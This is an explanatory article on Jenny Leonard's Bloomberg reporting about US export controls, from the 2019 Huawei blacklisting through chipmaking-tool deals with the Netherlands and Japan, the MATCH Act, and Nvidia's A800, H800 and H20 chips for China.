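# Jenny Leonard's Bloomberg reporting on US AI chip export controls

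## Who Jenny Leonard is, how export controls work, and her Huawei stories of 2019

Jenny Leonard is a journalist at Bloomberg News who covers trade and national security. Since 2019 she and her colleagues have reported on how the US government limits what Chinese companies can buy from American technology suppliers. The limits first applied to individual companies, such as the telecommunications equipment maker Huawei, and later to AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. Bloomberg often published these stories before any official announcement, citing unnamed sources.

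Leonard came to export controls from trade policy. She was an associate editor at Inside U.S. Trade, a specialist publication in Washington, when Bloomberg hired her to cover trade in the spring of 2018. *Leonard hired by Bloomberg to cover trade* (Roush, 2018) credits her with breaking stories about the first Trump administration's trade team. In January 2021 she joined Bloomberg's White House team (Roush, 2021, *Bloomberg's Leonard moving to White House team*), where she covered both Donald Trump and Joe Biden. She moved to Germany in April 2025 and writes there about "economic statecraft", according to the think tank Bruegel's biography, *Jenny Leonard*. She wrote on LinkedIn that the new job keeps "many of the topics I've been following for years" (quoted in Roush, 2025, *Bloomberg's Leonard moves to Germany*). In her Huawei stories, she reports what officials did and who objected, without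 arguing for or against the controls.

### How the controls work

An export control is a rule that forbids selling certain goods or technology abroad, or requires a government licence to do so. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on commercial goods that could also have military uses. It also decides on licence applications, usually together with the Defense, State and Energy departments.

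A country that wants advanced AI needs engineers, electricity, money and a great many AI chips. A foreign government can do little about the first three, but chips are easier to restrict because they are physical objects, a handful of companies (Nvidia above all) design the best ones, and the factories that make them depend on machines from a few US, Dutch and Japanese suppliers. Tarun Chhabra, a former White House technology official, argues in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that China already has the talent, power and capital but lacks the hardware, at least for now. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the purpose of the controls as slowing Chinese innovation, especially where it would help the Chinese military catch up. But the controls also give Chinese customers a strong reason to build their own chips. Huawei now makes AI chips, though ChinaTalk's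 *AI Hardware Net Assessment* presents the case that it cannot catch Nvidia.

In 2019, the US restricted exports to parties named on a list. It did not restrict AI chips for China as a whole until October 2022.

A control can depend on the product, on the destination, on the use or on the buyer. The Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that may receive US goods only under licence, works on the buyer. On 16 May 2019 BIS added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the US, as the law firm Duane Morris (2019) records. From then on an American supplier needed a licence to sell Huawei a memory chip or a copy of an office program, however harmless the product would have been in anyone else's hands. (BIS has since taken the focus on buyers further. Under guidance of 31 May 2026, the consultancy Sinolytics explains in *Who controls AI?*, exporters of advanced computing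 hardware may need a licence because of who owns the customer, wherever the customer sits.)

BIS reviews licence applications for listed companies with a "presumption of denial", meaning that it refuses them unless the applicant gives it a reason to approve. If officials lean towards refusal, they send a letter of "intent to deny", and the applicant has 20 days to change their minds. Applicants rarely succeed without new information, according to an expert quoted in FreightWaves' *Feds begin approving some export licenses for Huawei*.

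The listing hurt both Huawei and its American suppliers. Fortune (2019) reported that, by Huawei's count, 33 of its 93 core suppliers were American. The US chip industry sold Huawei roughly $11 billion of goods a year, and NeoPhotonics, a Californian supplier, had earned about 47% of one quarter's revenue from the company. Small American phone carriers relied on Huawei equipment and needed parts and software patches, so within days of the listing the Commerce Department issued a temporary general licence, a 90-day blanket permission that removed the need for individual applications. In August, BIS extended it until 18 November.

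### The blacklisting and the trade talks

Five days after the listing, Leonard, Wadhams and Talev (2019) reported in *Trump Blacklisted Huawei After China Trade War Negotiations Stalled* that officials had been discussing action against Huawei on security grounds for months but had held off to avoid disrupting the trade negotiations with China. They moved only once the talks had reached an impasse, and then had to scramble to put the measures in place. The timing of the tariff increase fits this account. Lawfare notes that the US raised its tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods from 10% to 25% on 10 May. Huawei went on the list six days later.

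In 2018 the Commerce Department barred ZTE, another Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, from buying American technology. ZTE almost collapsed within three months, and then Trump reversed the penalty because the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had asked him to. Leonard and colleagues reported that some officials feared Trump might also reverse an order against Huawei if they issued it while a trade deal was in reach, either as a favour to Xi or in exchange for Chinese purchases of soybeans. Huawei's executives also thought that a trade deal would bring their suppliers back, and they had been hoarding components since at least the middle of 2018 in case it took a while.

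The story attributes these details to unnamed "people familiar with the matter", Bloomberg's phrase for sources who know of a private discussion. They asked for anonymity because the deliberations were internal. A story of this kind usually comes from a reporter's beat, the officials, lobbyists and company lawyers she talks to every week. She hears of a meeting or a draft, looks for others who know of it, and agrees with each of them on how to describe them in print. Then she asks the departments and companies concerned to comment on the account. In this case the White House replied by pointing to a briefing from the week before, which neither confirmed nor denied anything. Editors also go over the text. BloombergQuint's *Trump Held Off Punishing Huawei Until China Trade Talks Stalled*, the same story under Bloomberg's own headline, lists three editors beneath the three reporters.

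The account contains information that no press release would, but readers can't tell from it how many people spoke, which of them worked for the government, or what they wanted. The sources may well have had a motive. An official who worries that the president will trade away a security measure has a good reason to tell a reporter, since publicity makes the trade more embarrassing. Such a motive doesn't make the account false, but it does affect what sources choose to leak.

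It also helps to separate what officials had decided from what they had only discussed. The listing was a decision, already public, and the unnamed sources supplied only the reasons and the timing. According to the same story, the plans against Huawei had possibly included economic sanctions, a different and potentially harsher measure. Officials chose the Entity List instead, but that didn't make the story less accurate. A report that an administration is considering a rule is correct if people in the administration really were considering it, even if the rule is never issued. Reporting that the administration has decided on a rule is a much stronger claim, and it looks bad if no rule appears. Headlines tend to blur the two, and officials sometimes float an option to see who complains.

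The administration denied that Huawei had anything to do with the trade talks. Just before the blacklisting, an anonymous official told Talev, Shields and Donnan (2019), also of Bloomberg, that a planned order on foreign telecommunications technology was unrelated to the latest escalation over trade. In an answer that the NZ Herald printed, the Commerce Department said the listing "stems from information available to the department". Daniel Russel, who had handled East Asia at the State Department under Barack Obama, said in the same article that waiting for the negotiations to fail "suggested it was politically motivated". South China Morning Post's *Inside Donald Trump's blacklisting of Huawei* attributed the decision to the hardliners' victory in a fight between two White House camps.

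These accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. Officials can hold a sincere security concern for months and still time their response around trade talks. Leonard and her colleagues documented that the talks delayed a security measure. They also raised, but did not settle, the question of whether Trump then used the measure to put pressure on Beijing. He had given people grounds to suspect this in December 2018, when he told Reuters that he would intervene in the US effort to extradite a Huawei executive, Meng Wanzhou, if that would help him get a trade deal.

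### Crops and licences

The evidence for bargaining grew stronger over the summer. In late June Trump and Xi agreed to a truce at the G20 summit in Japan, and Trump promised to let American companies sell more to Huawei. His promise caused some confusion at the Commerce Department, where a senior official had to tell enforcement staff to keep treating Huawei as blacklisted, according to GigaLaw's *Despite Trump's Statement, Commerce Dep't Says Huawei Still Blacklisted*.

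China then stopped buying American crops. On 8 August, Bloomberg reported, again citing people familiar with the matter, that the White House was holding off on the Huawei licences in response. The date comes from Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Holds Off on Huawei Licenses as China Halts Crop-Buying* (2019). It is not clear whether Leonard wrote the story, because BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. holds off on Huawei licences as China halts crop-buying* credits it only to "Bloomberg News". Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, had about 50 applications waiting at the time. Bloomberg explained that Trump's promise in Japan had depended on China buying more from American farmers, which Trump complained it had not done.

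The same article includes a denial from Trump, who had said the week before that Huawei was not related to the trade talks. On 9 August, a day after the story, he told reporters that the US would not do business with Huawei, but added that this did not rule out agreeing to "something if and when we make a trade deal" (Android Authority, 2019). The two statements are hard to reconcile, because if Huawei could be part of a trade deal, it was related to the trade talks.

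Shares in Micron and Western Digital, which supplied Huawei, fell by as much as 2.2% on news of the delay, according to The National's *US holds off on Huawei licenses as China stops buying farming goods*. In October, after negotiations had resumed, ExecutiveGov (2019) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had approved some licences. A source said an interim deal could include the licences and Chinese purchases of farm products.

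The licences began to go out only in November. For the main fact, Leonard and King (2019), in *Some Huawei U.S. Suppliers Get Commerce Okay to Resume Business, Others Denied*, relied on Ross's televised announcement rather than unnamed officials. He spoke of "290-something requests" and said that his department had started to send both approvals and letters of intent to deny. The version that Fortune ran did not name any company that had received a licence. A day later, Leonard and Bass (2019), in *Microsoft Among Companies Granted U.S. License to Sell Software to Huawei*, cited Microsoft's statement that the Commerce Department had allowed it on 20 November to export mass-market software to Huawei.

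A US official told Computerworld that the department had dealt with about half of roughly 300 requests, approving a quarter of the total and denying another quarter. That would be about 75 approvals, surprisingly many for a process that starts from a presumption of denial. IndustryWeek's *US Starts Granting, Denying Some Huawei Supply Licenses* (2019) quoted the department as saying that it was authorising "limited activities which do not pose a significant risk" to national security. Leonard and Bass reported that a group of senators from both parties asked Trump to suspend the approvals, and asked for a report to Congress on the criteria officials used to judge whether a licence posed a threat.

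The request for criteria was fair. Three weeks after the first approvals, Leonard and three colleagues reported that the US and China had agreed on a "Phase One" trade deal. Fortune's *Jenny Leonard*, a list of her work in the magazine, includes the story. The approvals may have been a concession to help secure the deal. The department may also have been separating harmless sales from risky ones, as it said, and the large number of refusals supports that reading. Duane Morris, a law firm with clients to advise and no obvious side to take, had judged in August that the Huawei measures were formally separate from the tariff dispute but clearly "implicated in the overall negotiations". That seems about right. The trade talks influenced when officials acted, but there is much less evidence that they influenced which sales officials allowed.

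The worst fear of the officials in the May story did not come true. Trump signed the Phase One deal in January 2020, and Huawei stayed on the list.

### Chips made abroad

Four months after the signing, the Commerce Department went further. The Entity List had left a gap, part of which American companies had been pointing out all along. Xilinx and Micron argued in 2019 that Huawei could easily get many of their products from rivals overseas, so a ban would hurt only American companies. US controls covered goods from the United States and, for a buyer in China, foreign goods in which controlled American content made up more than a quarter of the value. Most other foreign goods were not covered.

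For example, Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed a phone processor in China, and the manufacturer TSMC made it in Taiwan and shipped it to Huawei. No American company sold anything to Huawei, so the listing did not stop the sale. But HiSilicon used American design software, and TSMC's factories used American machines.

The foreign direct product rule uses this dependence to extend US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. The rule had existed for decades in a narrower form. On 15 May 2020 BIS rewrote it for Huawei, so that a foreign factory using certain American chipmaking tools needed a US licence before it could deliver chips made to Huawei's designs. Huawei could still buy standard chips designed by other companies. In August 2020 BIS extended the rule to foreign chips made with the specified American technology whenever Huawei was a party to the sale,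 whoever designed them. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September.

This extension mattered more for the later controls on AI chips than anything in the 2019 licence dispute, but no known story about it carries Leonard's byline. Her 2020 stories on Fortune's list cover the Phase One signing, the pandemic, delayed tariff payments and a plan for infrastructure spending.

The 2020 rule worked because almost every advanced chip factory in the world used American machines. The rule gave the Commerce Department a veto over chips that no American company had designed, made or sold. It did not stop Chinese chipmakers from buying most of those machines.

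## Chipmaking tools: from the SMIC debate to the deal with the Netherlands and Japan

After the 2020 rule cut Huawei off from TSMC, Huawei needed a Chinese factory to make its chips. The obvious candidate was Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corp. (SMIC), China's largest chipmaker, based in Shanghai. The Commerce Department put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, but on fairly mild terms. BIS would refuse licences for machines "uniquely required" to make advanced chips and would consider most other applications case by case.

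Most machines in a chip factory can be used for more than one generation of chips. The same equipment can etch wafers for a car's electronics or for a phone processor, so American suppliers could keep selling SMIC much of what it needed. In December 2021, Leonard and King (2021) reported in *Shares of China's largest chipmaker sink to lowest close* that the Biden administration was considering a stricter rule, worded to cover any machine "capable for use" in advanced production, even if customers also used it for simpler parts. Three American toolmakers, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, stood to lose much of their business with SMIC.

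The National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, was due to consider the proposal at a meeting that Thursday. Leonard and King reported that the agencies were split. The Defense Department and the council's staff wanted the United States to go ahead alone. The Commerce Department wanted to bring in the other countries that make such tools first, because otherwise companies like Tokyo Electron in Japan could take over the sales that the Americans gave up. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, had openly made a similar point to Bloomberg's journalists the week before, saying that a US control was "not effective" if China could get the same equipment from an ally.

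SMIC's shares fell 6.4% in Hong Kong, to their lowest close in nearly a year, over a change that nobody had yet approved. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, had been pressing for the change for about a year. The new information in the story was that senior officials were about to discuss it, and which of them supported it.

### The October 2022 rules

BIS did not make the change in the months that followed. Instead, on 7 October 2022, it published controls on China as a whole. One part restricted sales of powerful AI chips, and the other was meant to keep Chinese companies from making advanced chips themselves. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an early 2023 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains how the second part worked.

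BIS first defined which chips counted as advanced. Logic chips, which do the calculating, qualified at 16 nanometres or below. (These figures are labels for generations of manufacturing technology, and smaller means newer.) DRAM, a computer's working memory, qualified at 18 nanometres or below, and NAND, which stores files, at 128 layers or more.

BIS then set different rules for two groups of tools. The first was eleven types of machine useful only for advanced chips. Selling one to any factory in China now required a licence, which BIS would presumptively refuse if the factory was Chinese-owned. The second was a much longer list of machines that can make both old and new chips. These required a licence only if the factory produced chips beyond the thresholds, but BIS would then presumptively refuse all licences for a Chinese-owned factory. In CSIS's example, a SMIC plant making 14-nanometre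 chips could buy neither kind of machine, while a plant making 28-nanometre chips could still buy the general-purpose ones.

So BIS considered the factory as well as the machine, rather than adopting either phrase from the 2021 debate. The new rule was at least as strict as "capable for use" for SMIC's most advanced plants, and close to the previous rule for its older ones. This was a sensible way to restrict advanced production without shutting down the rest, but it depended on tools staying in the factory that had ordered them.

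The controls also covered components and technical advice. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *United States Creates New Export Controls on China for Semi-Conductor Manufacturing Technology* (2022), pointed to new limits on American companies' help with chip production in China and called the overall effect an "effective embargo". Soon after the rules came out, though, the Commerce Department gave Taiwanese and South Korean companies one-year authorisations to keep equipping their advanced plants in China.

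The Pentagon and the National Security Council got their way on timing. The administration consulted its allies but then acted alone. According to CSIS, it did so because Chinese chipmakers were buying equipment as fast as they could in expectation of a ban, and because Washington wanted to show that it would not ask its allies to bear costs that it would not bear itself. The Commerce Department's objection still had some influence on the content of the controls, because the eleven types of equipment had no foreign substitute.

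CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace American tools on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Developing rival machines had not been worth the money for Dutch and Japanese companies while American companies dominated those markets, but it might be with the Americans locked out of China. The law firm Steptoe noted in *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* that BIS clearly hoped to enlist other governments and had offered to replace its own controls with multilateral ones if they agreed.

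Leonard's own part in covering the October rules is unclear, as no story about them from that month is confirmed as hers.

### A deal that nobody announced

According to CSIS, Washington wanted Dutch and Japanese companies to stop selling China their best lithography machines and not to fill the gaps that American toolmakers had left. Lithography machines use light to project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Dutch and Japanese companies held more than 99% of the world market for them in 2019, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). The Dutch government had stopped licensing EUV machines for China in 2019, so the argument was about the next most advanced type, deep ultraviolet (DUV), especially its "immersion" version, which projects the light through a film of water to print finer patterns.

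In December 2022 Bloomberg reported that Japan and the Netherlands had agreed in principle to join the US controls. The version in the Taipei Times names no reporter and relies on people familiar with the matter, who expected an announcement within weeks and a ban on machinery able to make chips of 14 nanometres or better. That technology was then at least three generations behind the leading edge, but it was SMIC's second-best. One source said the Japanese government had to overcome resistance from companies that didn't want to lose their Chinese sales.

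In late January 2023, Leonard and her colleague Cagan Koc reported that the three governments had reached an agreement in Washington that Friday. Their story, as The Japan Times carried it, said the governments did not plan to announce the restrictions and could take months to put them into effect while the Dutch and the Japanese settled the legal details.

That proved right, but the December forecast that an announcement would come within weeks was wrong. The Dutch trade minister told parliament about the planned controls in March 2023, and the Japanese government published its plans at the end of the month. Japan's rules took effect in July and the Dutch rules at the start of September, about seven months after the agreement. The delay gave Chinese chipmakers time to stock up on tools.

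The sources had also made the restrictions sound simpler than they were. Both governments required licences rather than imposing bans, and neither named China. They defined the machines by technical properties rather than by the generation of chip a buyer might make with them. Japan listed 23 types of equipment. The Dutch rule covered ASML's newer immersion machines and some other tools, but left out two older immersion models that can also make chips of 14 nanometres or better. The United States restricted sales of those two to advanced Chinese factories in October 2023, and the Dutch government took over the licensing a year later. A "ban on machinery capable of 14 nanometres" was a fair summary of the aim, but would have misled readers about which machines ASML could still ship.

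Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" described the agreement better than "deal", because details remained open. The think tank itself still called it a deal and a major diplomatic achievement. It also praised the administration as "remarkably leak-proof", which was true of the agreement's contents. Bloomberg had reported the agreement twice, but its sources had revealed only that it existed and roughly what it was for, and had kept the list of machines to themselves. All three governments had a reason for secrecy, since China might punish whichever of them signed first and most publicly.

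The law was another reason the deal was informal. The main international forum for such controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, can change its list only if every member agrees, and Russia is a member. An EU-wide measure would also have needed unanimity. EU law lets a single government require licences on its own in certain cases, and the Netherlands did so. The three countries therefore had separate national controls without a treaty, which allowed each government to read its own obligations narrowly, as later happened.

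### China's warning to Japan

By 2024 the US also wanted its allies to stop their engineers from maintaining machines already in China. That September, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had repeatedly threatened Japan with severe economic retaliation if it tightened its controls on selling and servicing chipmaking tools. Toyota had privately told the Japanese government that China might respond by cutting off minerals that carmakers need.

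Toyota was worried about Chinese retaliation even though it doesn't make chipmaking tools. Japan's tool exports to China earn money for a few specialist companies, but the retaliation could fall on the country's biggest manufacturer. A government that counts only the chip industry's losses will underestimate the cost of a control. The threat was credible because China had already required licences in 2023 for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips.

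On 2 December 2024 the Biden administration issued its last big package of tool controls. BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to many chipmaking tools made abroad, but exempted a group of countries that included Japan and the Netherlands. This left the two most important allies to run their own controls. Manufacturers in South Korea and Taiwan were not exempt. BIS also added about 140 names to the Entity List, but not ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading maker of DRAM.

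Two months later, Hawkins, Koc and Leonard (2025) explained the omission in *Trump team seeks to toughen Biden's chip controls over China*. Biden's officials had seriously considered putting CXMT on the US blacklist, which would have barred it from American technology, but gave up because Japan objected. The reporters don't say why, but China's threats and Japanese toolmakers' sales to CXMT are both plausible reasons.

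### The plans of February 2025

The same story described what Trump's new officials wanted to do about tools, and there were three main plans.

US officials met Japanese and Dutch officials to discuss keeping Tokyo Electron and ASML engineers from maintaining equipment in China. Chipmaking machines lose precision without regular service, so a ban would hurt even factories that already had all the machines they needed. Two senior Biden officials told Bloomberg that they had reached a "handshake agreement" on this with the Dutch government, which backed away after Trump won the election. An informal agreement binds only as long as both sides want it to, and outsiders can't check what the Dutch promised because the only account comes from the Americans who felt let down.

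The second plan was to block CXMT after all. The third was to close a gap in the restrictions on SMIC that had existed since the US adopted its factory-by-factory approach in 2022. Biden had effectively stopped shipments to some SMIC plants but allowed case-by-case review for others, and some officials feared that SMIC was buying tools for the permitted plants and using them in the restricted ones.

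Tokyo Electron's shares fell 4.4% after the report. Hawkins and colleagues presented the talks as an early sign that Trump meant to expand Biden's controls, but warned that any new rules could take months. None of the three plans became a BIS rule. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, written after April 2026, notes that the controls on chips and chipmaking tools had not been substantively updated since December 2024, and that the administration had even considered loosening them. The officials in the story may well have wanted everything they described, but Trump either did not want it enough or wanted other things from Beijing more.

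### The MATCH Act

The three plans survived in Congress, where members of both chambers introduced a bill in April 2026 to write them into law. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker entry, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), lists 19 Republican and 9 Democratic co-sponsors in the House. The Foreign Affairs Committee there advanced the bill on 22 April.

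According to a summary from the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), a Republican backer of the bill, the commerce secretary would identify "chokepoint" equipment that China cannot make for itself, such as immersion DUV machines. Nobody could sell or service that equipment anywhere in China. Every plant run by SMIC, CXMT, Huawei, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong or the NAND memory maker YMTC would count as restricted, so it would no longer matter which SMIC building a machine ended up in. Allies would have 150 days to bring their own rules into line. If they could not show progress, the United States would apply its controls to foreign-made tools containing American software, technology or components.

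In 2021 the Commerce Department wanted to persuade the allies before acting, while the Pentagon wanted to go ahead without them. The bill would allow five months to persuade the allies, after which the United States would go ahead without them.

House members softened some parts in a revised version. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* mentions concessions on one kind of etching tool and on equipment installed in the restricted plants. The revision kept the deadline, the five company names and the limits on immersion machines. The Tom's Hardware article describes the shift of authority from the executive to Congress as the biggest change. Reiners (2026) is less sure in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, because the White House would still decide how strictly to apply the law. The two views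 are compatible, since a president can't bargain away a statute as easily as a BIS rule but can be slow to enforce it.

For months the bill looked unlikely to pass. Then a scandal over Nvidia chips smuggled to China strengthened the hardliners in Washington, and by mid-November 2026 Reiners expected Congress to include the bill in the annual defence act.

IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) puts China's share of ASML's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion at 33%, while Reiners gives about a fifth of annual revenue, perhaps for a different year. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%. According to IO+, CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would have little effect on them at first. Without ASML's maintenance, however,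 the share of usable chips from Chinese factories would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months. If those estimates are right, servicing is the part of the bill that would hurt China soonest, and the Dutch had already backed away on it once.

The Dutch government had lobbied against the bill since June. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the government told POLITICO in November that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners. It insists on deciding its own export controls and prefers to judge licences case by case. It also fears that a blanket ban would push China to develop its own machines faster. Critics add that Washington would be punishing ASML for selling to China while Nvidia still sells AI chips there. Reiners warns that China could retaliate, noting that its 2025 rare-earth controls, a response to American trade measures,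 also hit European companies.

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has its own stake because Zeiss and Trumpf, both German companies, are key suppliers to ASML. Xinhua is China's state news agency and has an interest in highlighting disputes between Washington and its allies, but here it was relaying POLITICO's reporting. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said after the meeting that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also defended the existing European controls as effective, with "no leakage", a remark that Euronews' *EU tells Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe* (2026) also reports.

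The remark doesn't quite answer the Americans, because leakage means goods slipping past the controls, and the bill's sponsors mainly complain about sales and repairs that European law permits. Šefčovič's point about consent is harder to dismiss. The 2023 agreement worked, as far as it did, because the Dutch and Japanese governments chose to enforce it with their own customs officers and licensing staff. Washington would still need their help to find out what ASML's engineers were doing in China.

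The protests intensified in early December. Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, called the bill "extremely unwise" while standing beside the French president in Paris. The Dutch parliament wrote to Congress that Washington risked undermining the technological lead it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). On 4 December, with a vote in Congress approaching, Jetten said his cabinet would send a letter too, Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026) reported.

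## Nvidia's chips for China: from the 2022 limits to the H20 and H200

The October 2022 rules also restricted finished AI chips, and Nvidia had the most to lose. BIS set two numerical thresholds instead of naming Nvidia's products, and a chip that reached both needed a licence for China, which BIS would normally refuse. BIS changed the thresholds after Nvidia designed chips that stayed below them.

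### Designing to a limit

Training a large AI model can take thousands of chips working together on one calculation. How long it takes depends on how fast each chip calculates and how quickly the chips pass results to each other, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a limit for each. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for any chip whose links to other chips could carry 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more and whose processing power scored 4,800 or more.

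The score is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, and the multiplication makes speeds at different lengths comparable. If a chip scores differently at different lengths, the highest score counts. BIS takes the speeds from the maker's manuals and brochures.

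Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to the company's specifications. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, just over the first limit. Its links run at 600 GB/s, exactly at the second. The A100 needed a licence because it reached both limits. In November 2022 Nvidia released the A800 for Chinese customers, which was essentially the same chip with its links slowed to 400 GB/s. The A800 still scored 4,992, but Nvidia could sell it without a licence because it reached only one of the two limits. The H800 was a similar version of the newer and much faster H100.

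All of this was legal and unsurprising. Because the limit was numerical, Nvidia knew exactly what it could sell. It reduced link speed, which its customers could partly make up for with clever programming, as the Chinese AI company DeepSeek did when it trained its models on H800s.

### The chief executives go to Washington

By the summer of 2023 the administration was preparing to tighten the limits. Leonard and Ian King reported in July that the heads of chip companies were going to Washington to fight restrictions on sales to China. Fortune ran the story on 15 July and, in its headline, gave their motive as protecting "their bottom lines". The chiefs of Intel, Qualcomm and Nvidia met senior officials the following Monday. That day their trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, asked the government not to add restrictions until it had assessed the existing ones.

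The industry has made much the same case ever since. It argues that China is the largest market for chips, so losing it leaves American companies with less money for research. Nvidia also argues that restrictions make China more determined to do without American technology. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) invited comments on the 2022 rules, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign suppliers, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap. BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it shared the concern about putting American companies at a disadvantage, but it still tightened the limits.

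The usual reply to the industry is that China can't fill the gap soon. In *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, Feng and Allyn (2025) quote Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry at Tufts University, as saying that even the chips Nvidia had weakened for China were better than many, perhaps most, Chinese ones, and that China could not make as many chips as it needed.

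Both sides may be right, because they are talking about different periods. Chinese companies gain computing power as soon as Nvidia sells them chips, while blocking those sales gives Huawei customers for years to come. Someone who thinks the next few years of AI will be decisive should worry more about the sales. But the industry's argument assumes that China would try less hard to replace Nvidia if it could buy freely. That is doubtful, because the Chinese government set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls.

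### The October 2023 update

BIS published the new limits on 17 October 2023. The National Law Review explains that they removed the link-speed test, so a score of 4,800 was enough on its own to restrict a chip. Officials said a new "performance density" test would catch the A800 and H800, according to the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily. But both chips already scored above 4,800, so removing the link-speed test would have caught them anyway.

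The density test was meant to stop companies from avoiding the 4,800 limit by offering many small chips that each scored below it but matched a restricted chip when combined. The law firm Wiley describes this workaround in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. BIS calculated density by dividing a chip's score by its area in square millimetres. A chip with a score as low as 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. For some chips below the licensing thresholds, exporters had to notify BIS before a sale and could go ahead if it didn't object. These chips scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

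Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 2,368. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9. The score and the density are both just low enough to keep the chip out of the middle band.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence for China under the 2022 limits | Licence for China under the 2023 limits |
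|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |

The H20 calculates at less than a sixth of the H100's speed, but its links to other chips are just as fast and its memory is faster, because BIS had dropped its limit on link speed and had never limited memory speed. Memory speed matters a great deal for inference, running a finished model to answer users. As chatbots spread, inference took up a growing share of the world's AI computing, which made the H20 more attractive than its score suggests.

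No known story about the October 2023 update carries Leonard's byline, and Fortune's list of her work has no entries between July 2023 and July 2024.

### The H20 story of January 2025

On 29 January 2025, nine days after Trump returned to office, Mackenzie Hawkins and Leonard reported for Bloomberg that his officials were considering restrictions on the H20. *Trump officials discuss tighter curbs on Nvidia’s China sales* cited people familiar with the matter. The talks were at a very early stage, and a decision was probably a long way off because the relevant departments had barely begun to hire. Staff in the Biden administration had recommended the same step, but their superiors had not taken it. Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that day that he would be "very strong" on chip controls but gave no details.

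Nvidia replied that Biden's limits were based on "performance levels reached five years ago". That was roughly true, since the A100 dated from 2020, but it is a weak objection because the limits were meant to hold China at an older level while American companies advanced.

Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 6.9%. The financial site TipRanks, which credited the story to both reporters, listed the shares down 6% at $121.12. Investors were already nervous about DeepSeek, which said its new model had matched American rivals at a fraction of the cost and with older Nvidia chips. Alarm over the model had wiped almost $1 trillion off technology stocks on the Monday of that week. DeepSeek also made the story easier to believe, because it gave officials a new reason to restrict the chips Nvidia could still sell to China.

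In their February story on Trump's plans, Hawkins and colleagues reported that some National Security Council officials under Biden had wanted to restrict the H20 before they left office, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo declined, for reasons the reporters don't give. The council and the Commerce Department had also been on opposite sides of the SMIC debate in 2021. If the H20 had stayed on sale largely because one cabinet member refused to act, her departure made new limits more likely, and even very early talks among her successors were newsworthy.

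### A licence requirement and its reversal

On 9 April, Feng and Allyn reported for the broadcaster NPR that the White House had put on hold restrictions on the H20 that had been ready to take effect that week. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had just attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club. One source said the change came after Nvidia promised to invest in American data centres.

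If there was a pause, it was short. On 15 April, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it on 9 April, the day of the NPR report, that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement would last indefinitely and also covered other chips with the same memory speed or link speed, which the 2023 limits had not restricted. Nvidia expected it to cost up to $5.5 billion in unsold stock and related charges.

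Hawkins and Leonard correctly identified the chip and the direction of policy. Their timing was less accurate, since the decision described as a "long ways off" came ten weeks later. Their sources may have been thinking of a published rule, which takes longer. BIS instead imposed the licence requirement by notifying the company directly. A person familiar with the agency supported the story's point about staffing, telling Feng and Allyn that a lack of staff at BIS had delayed the restrictions.

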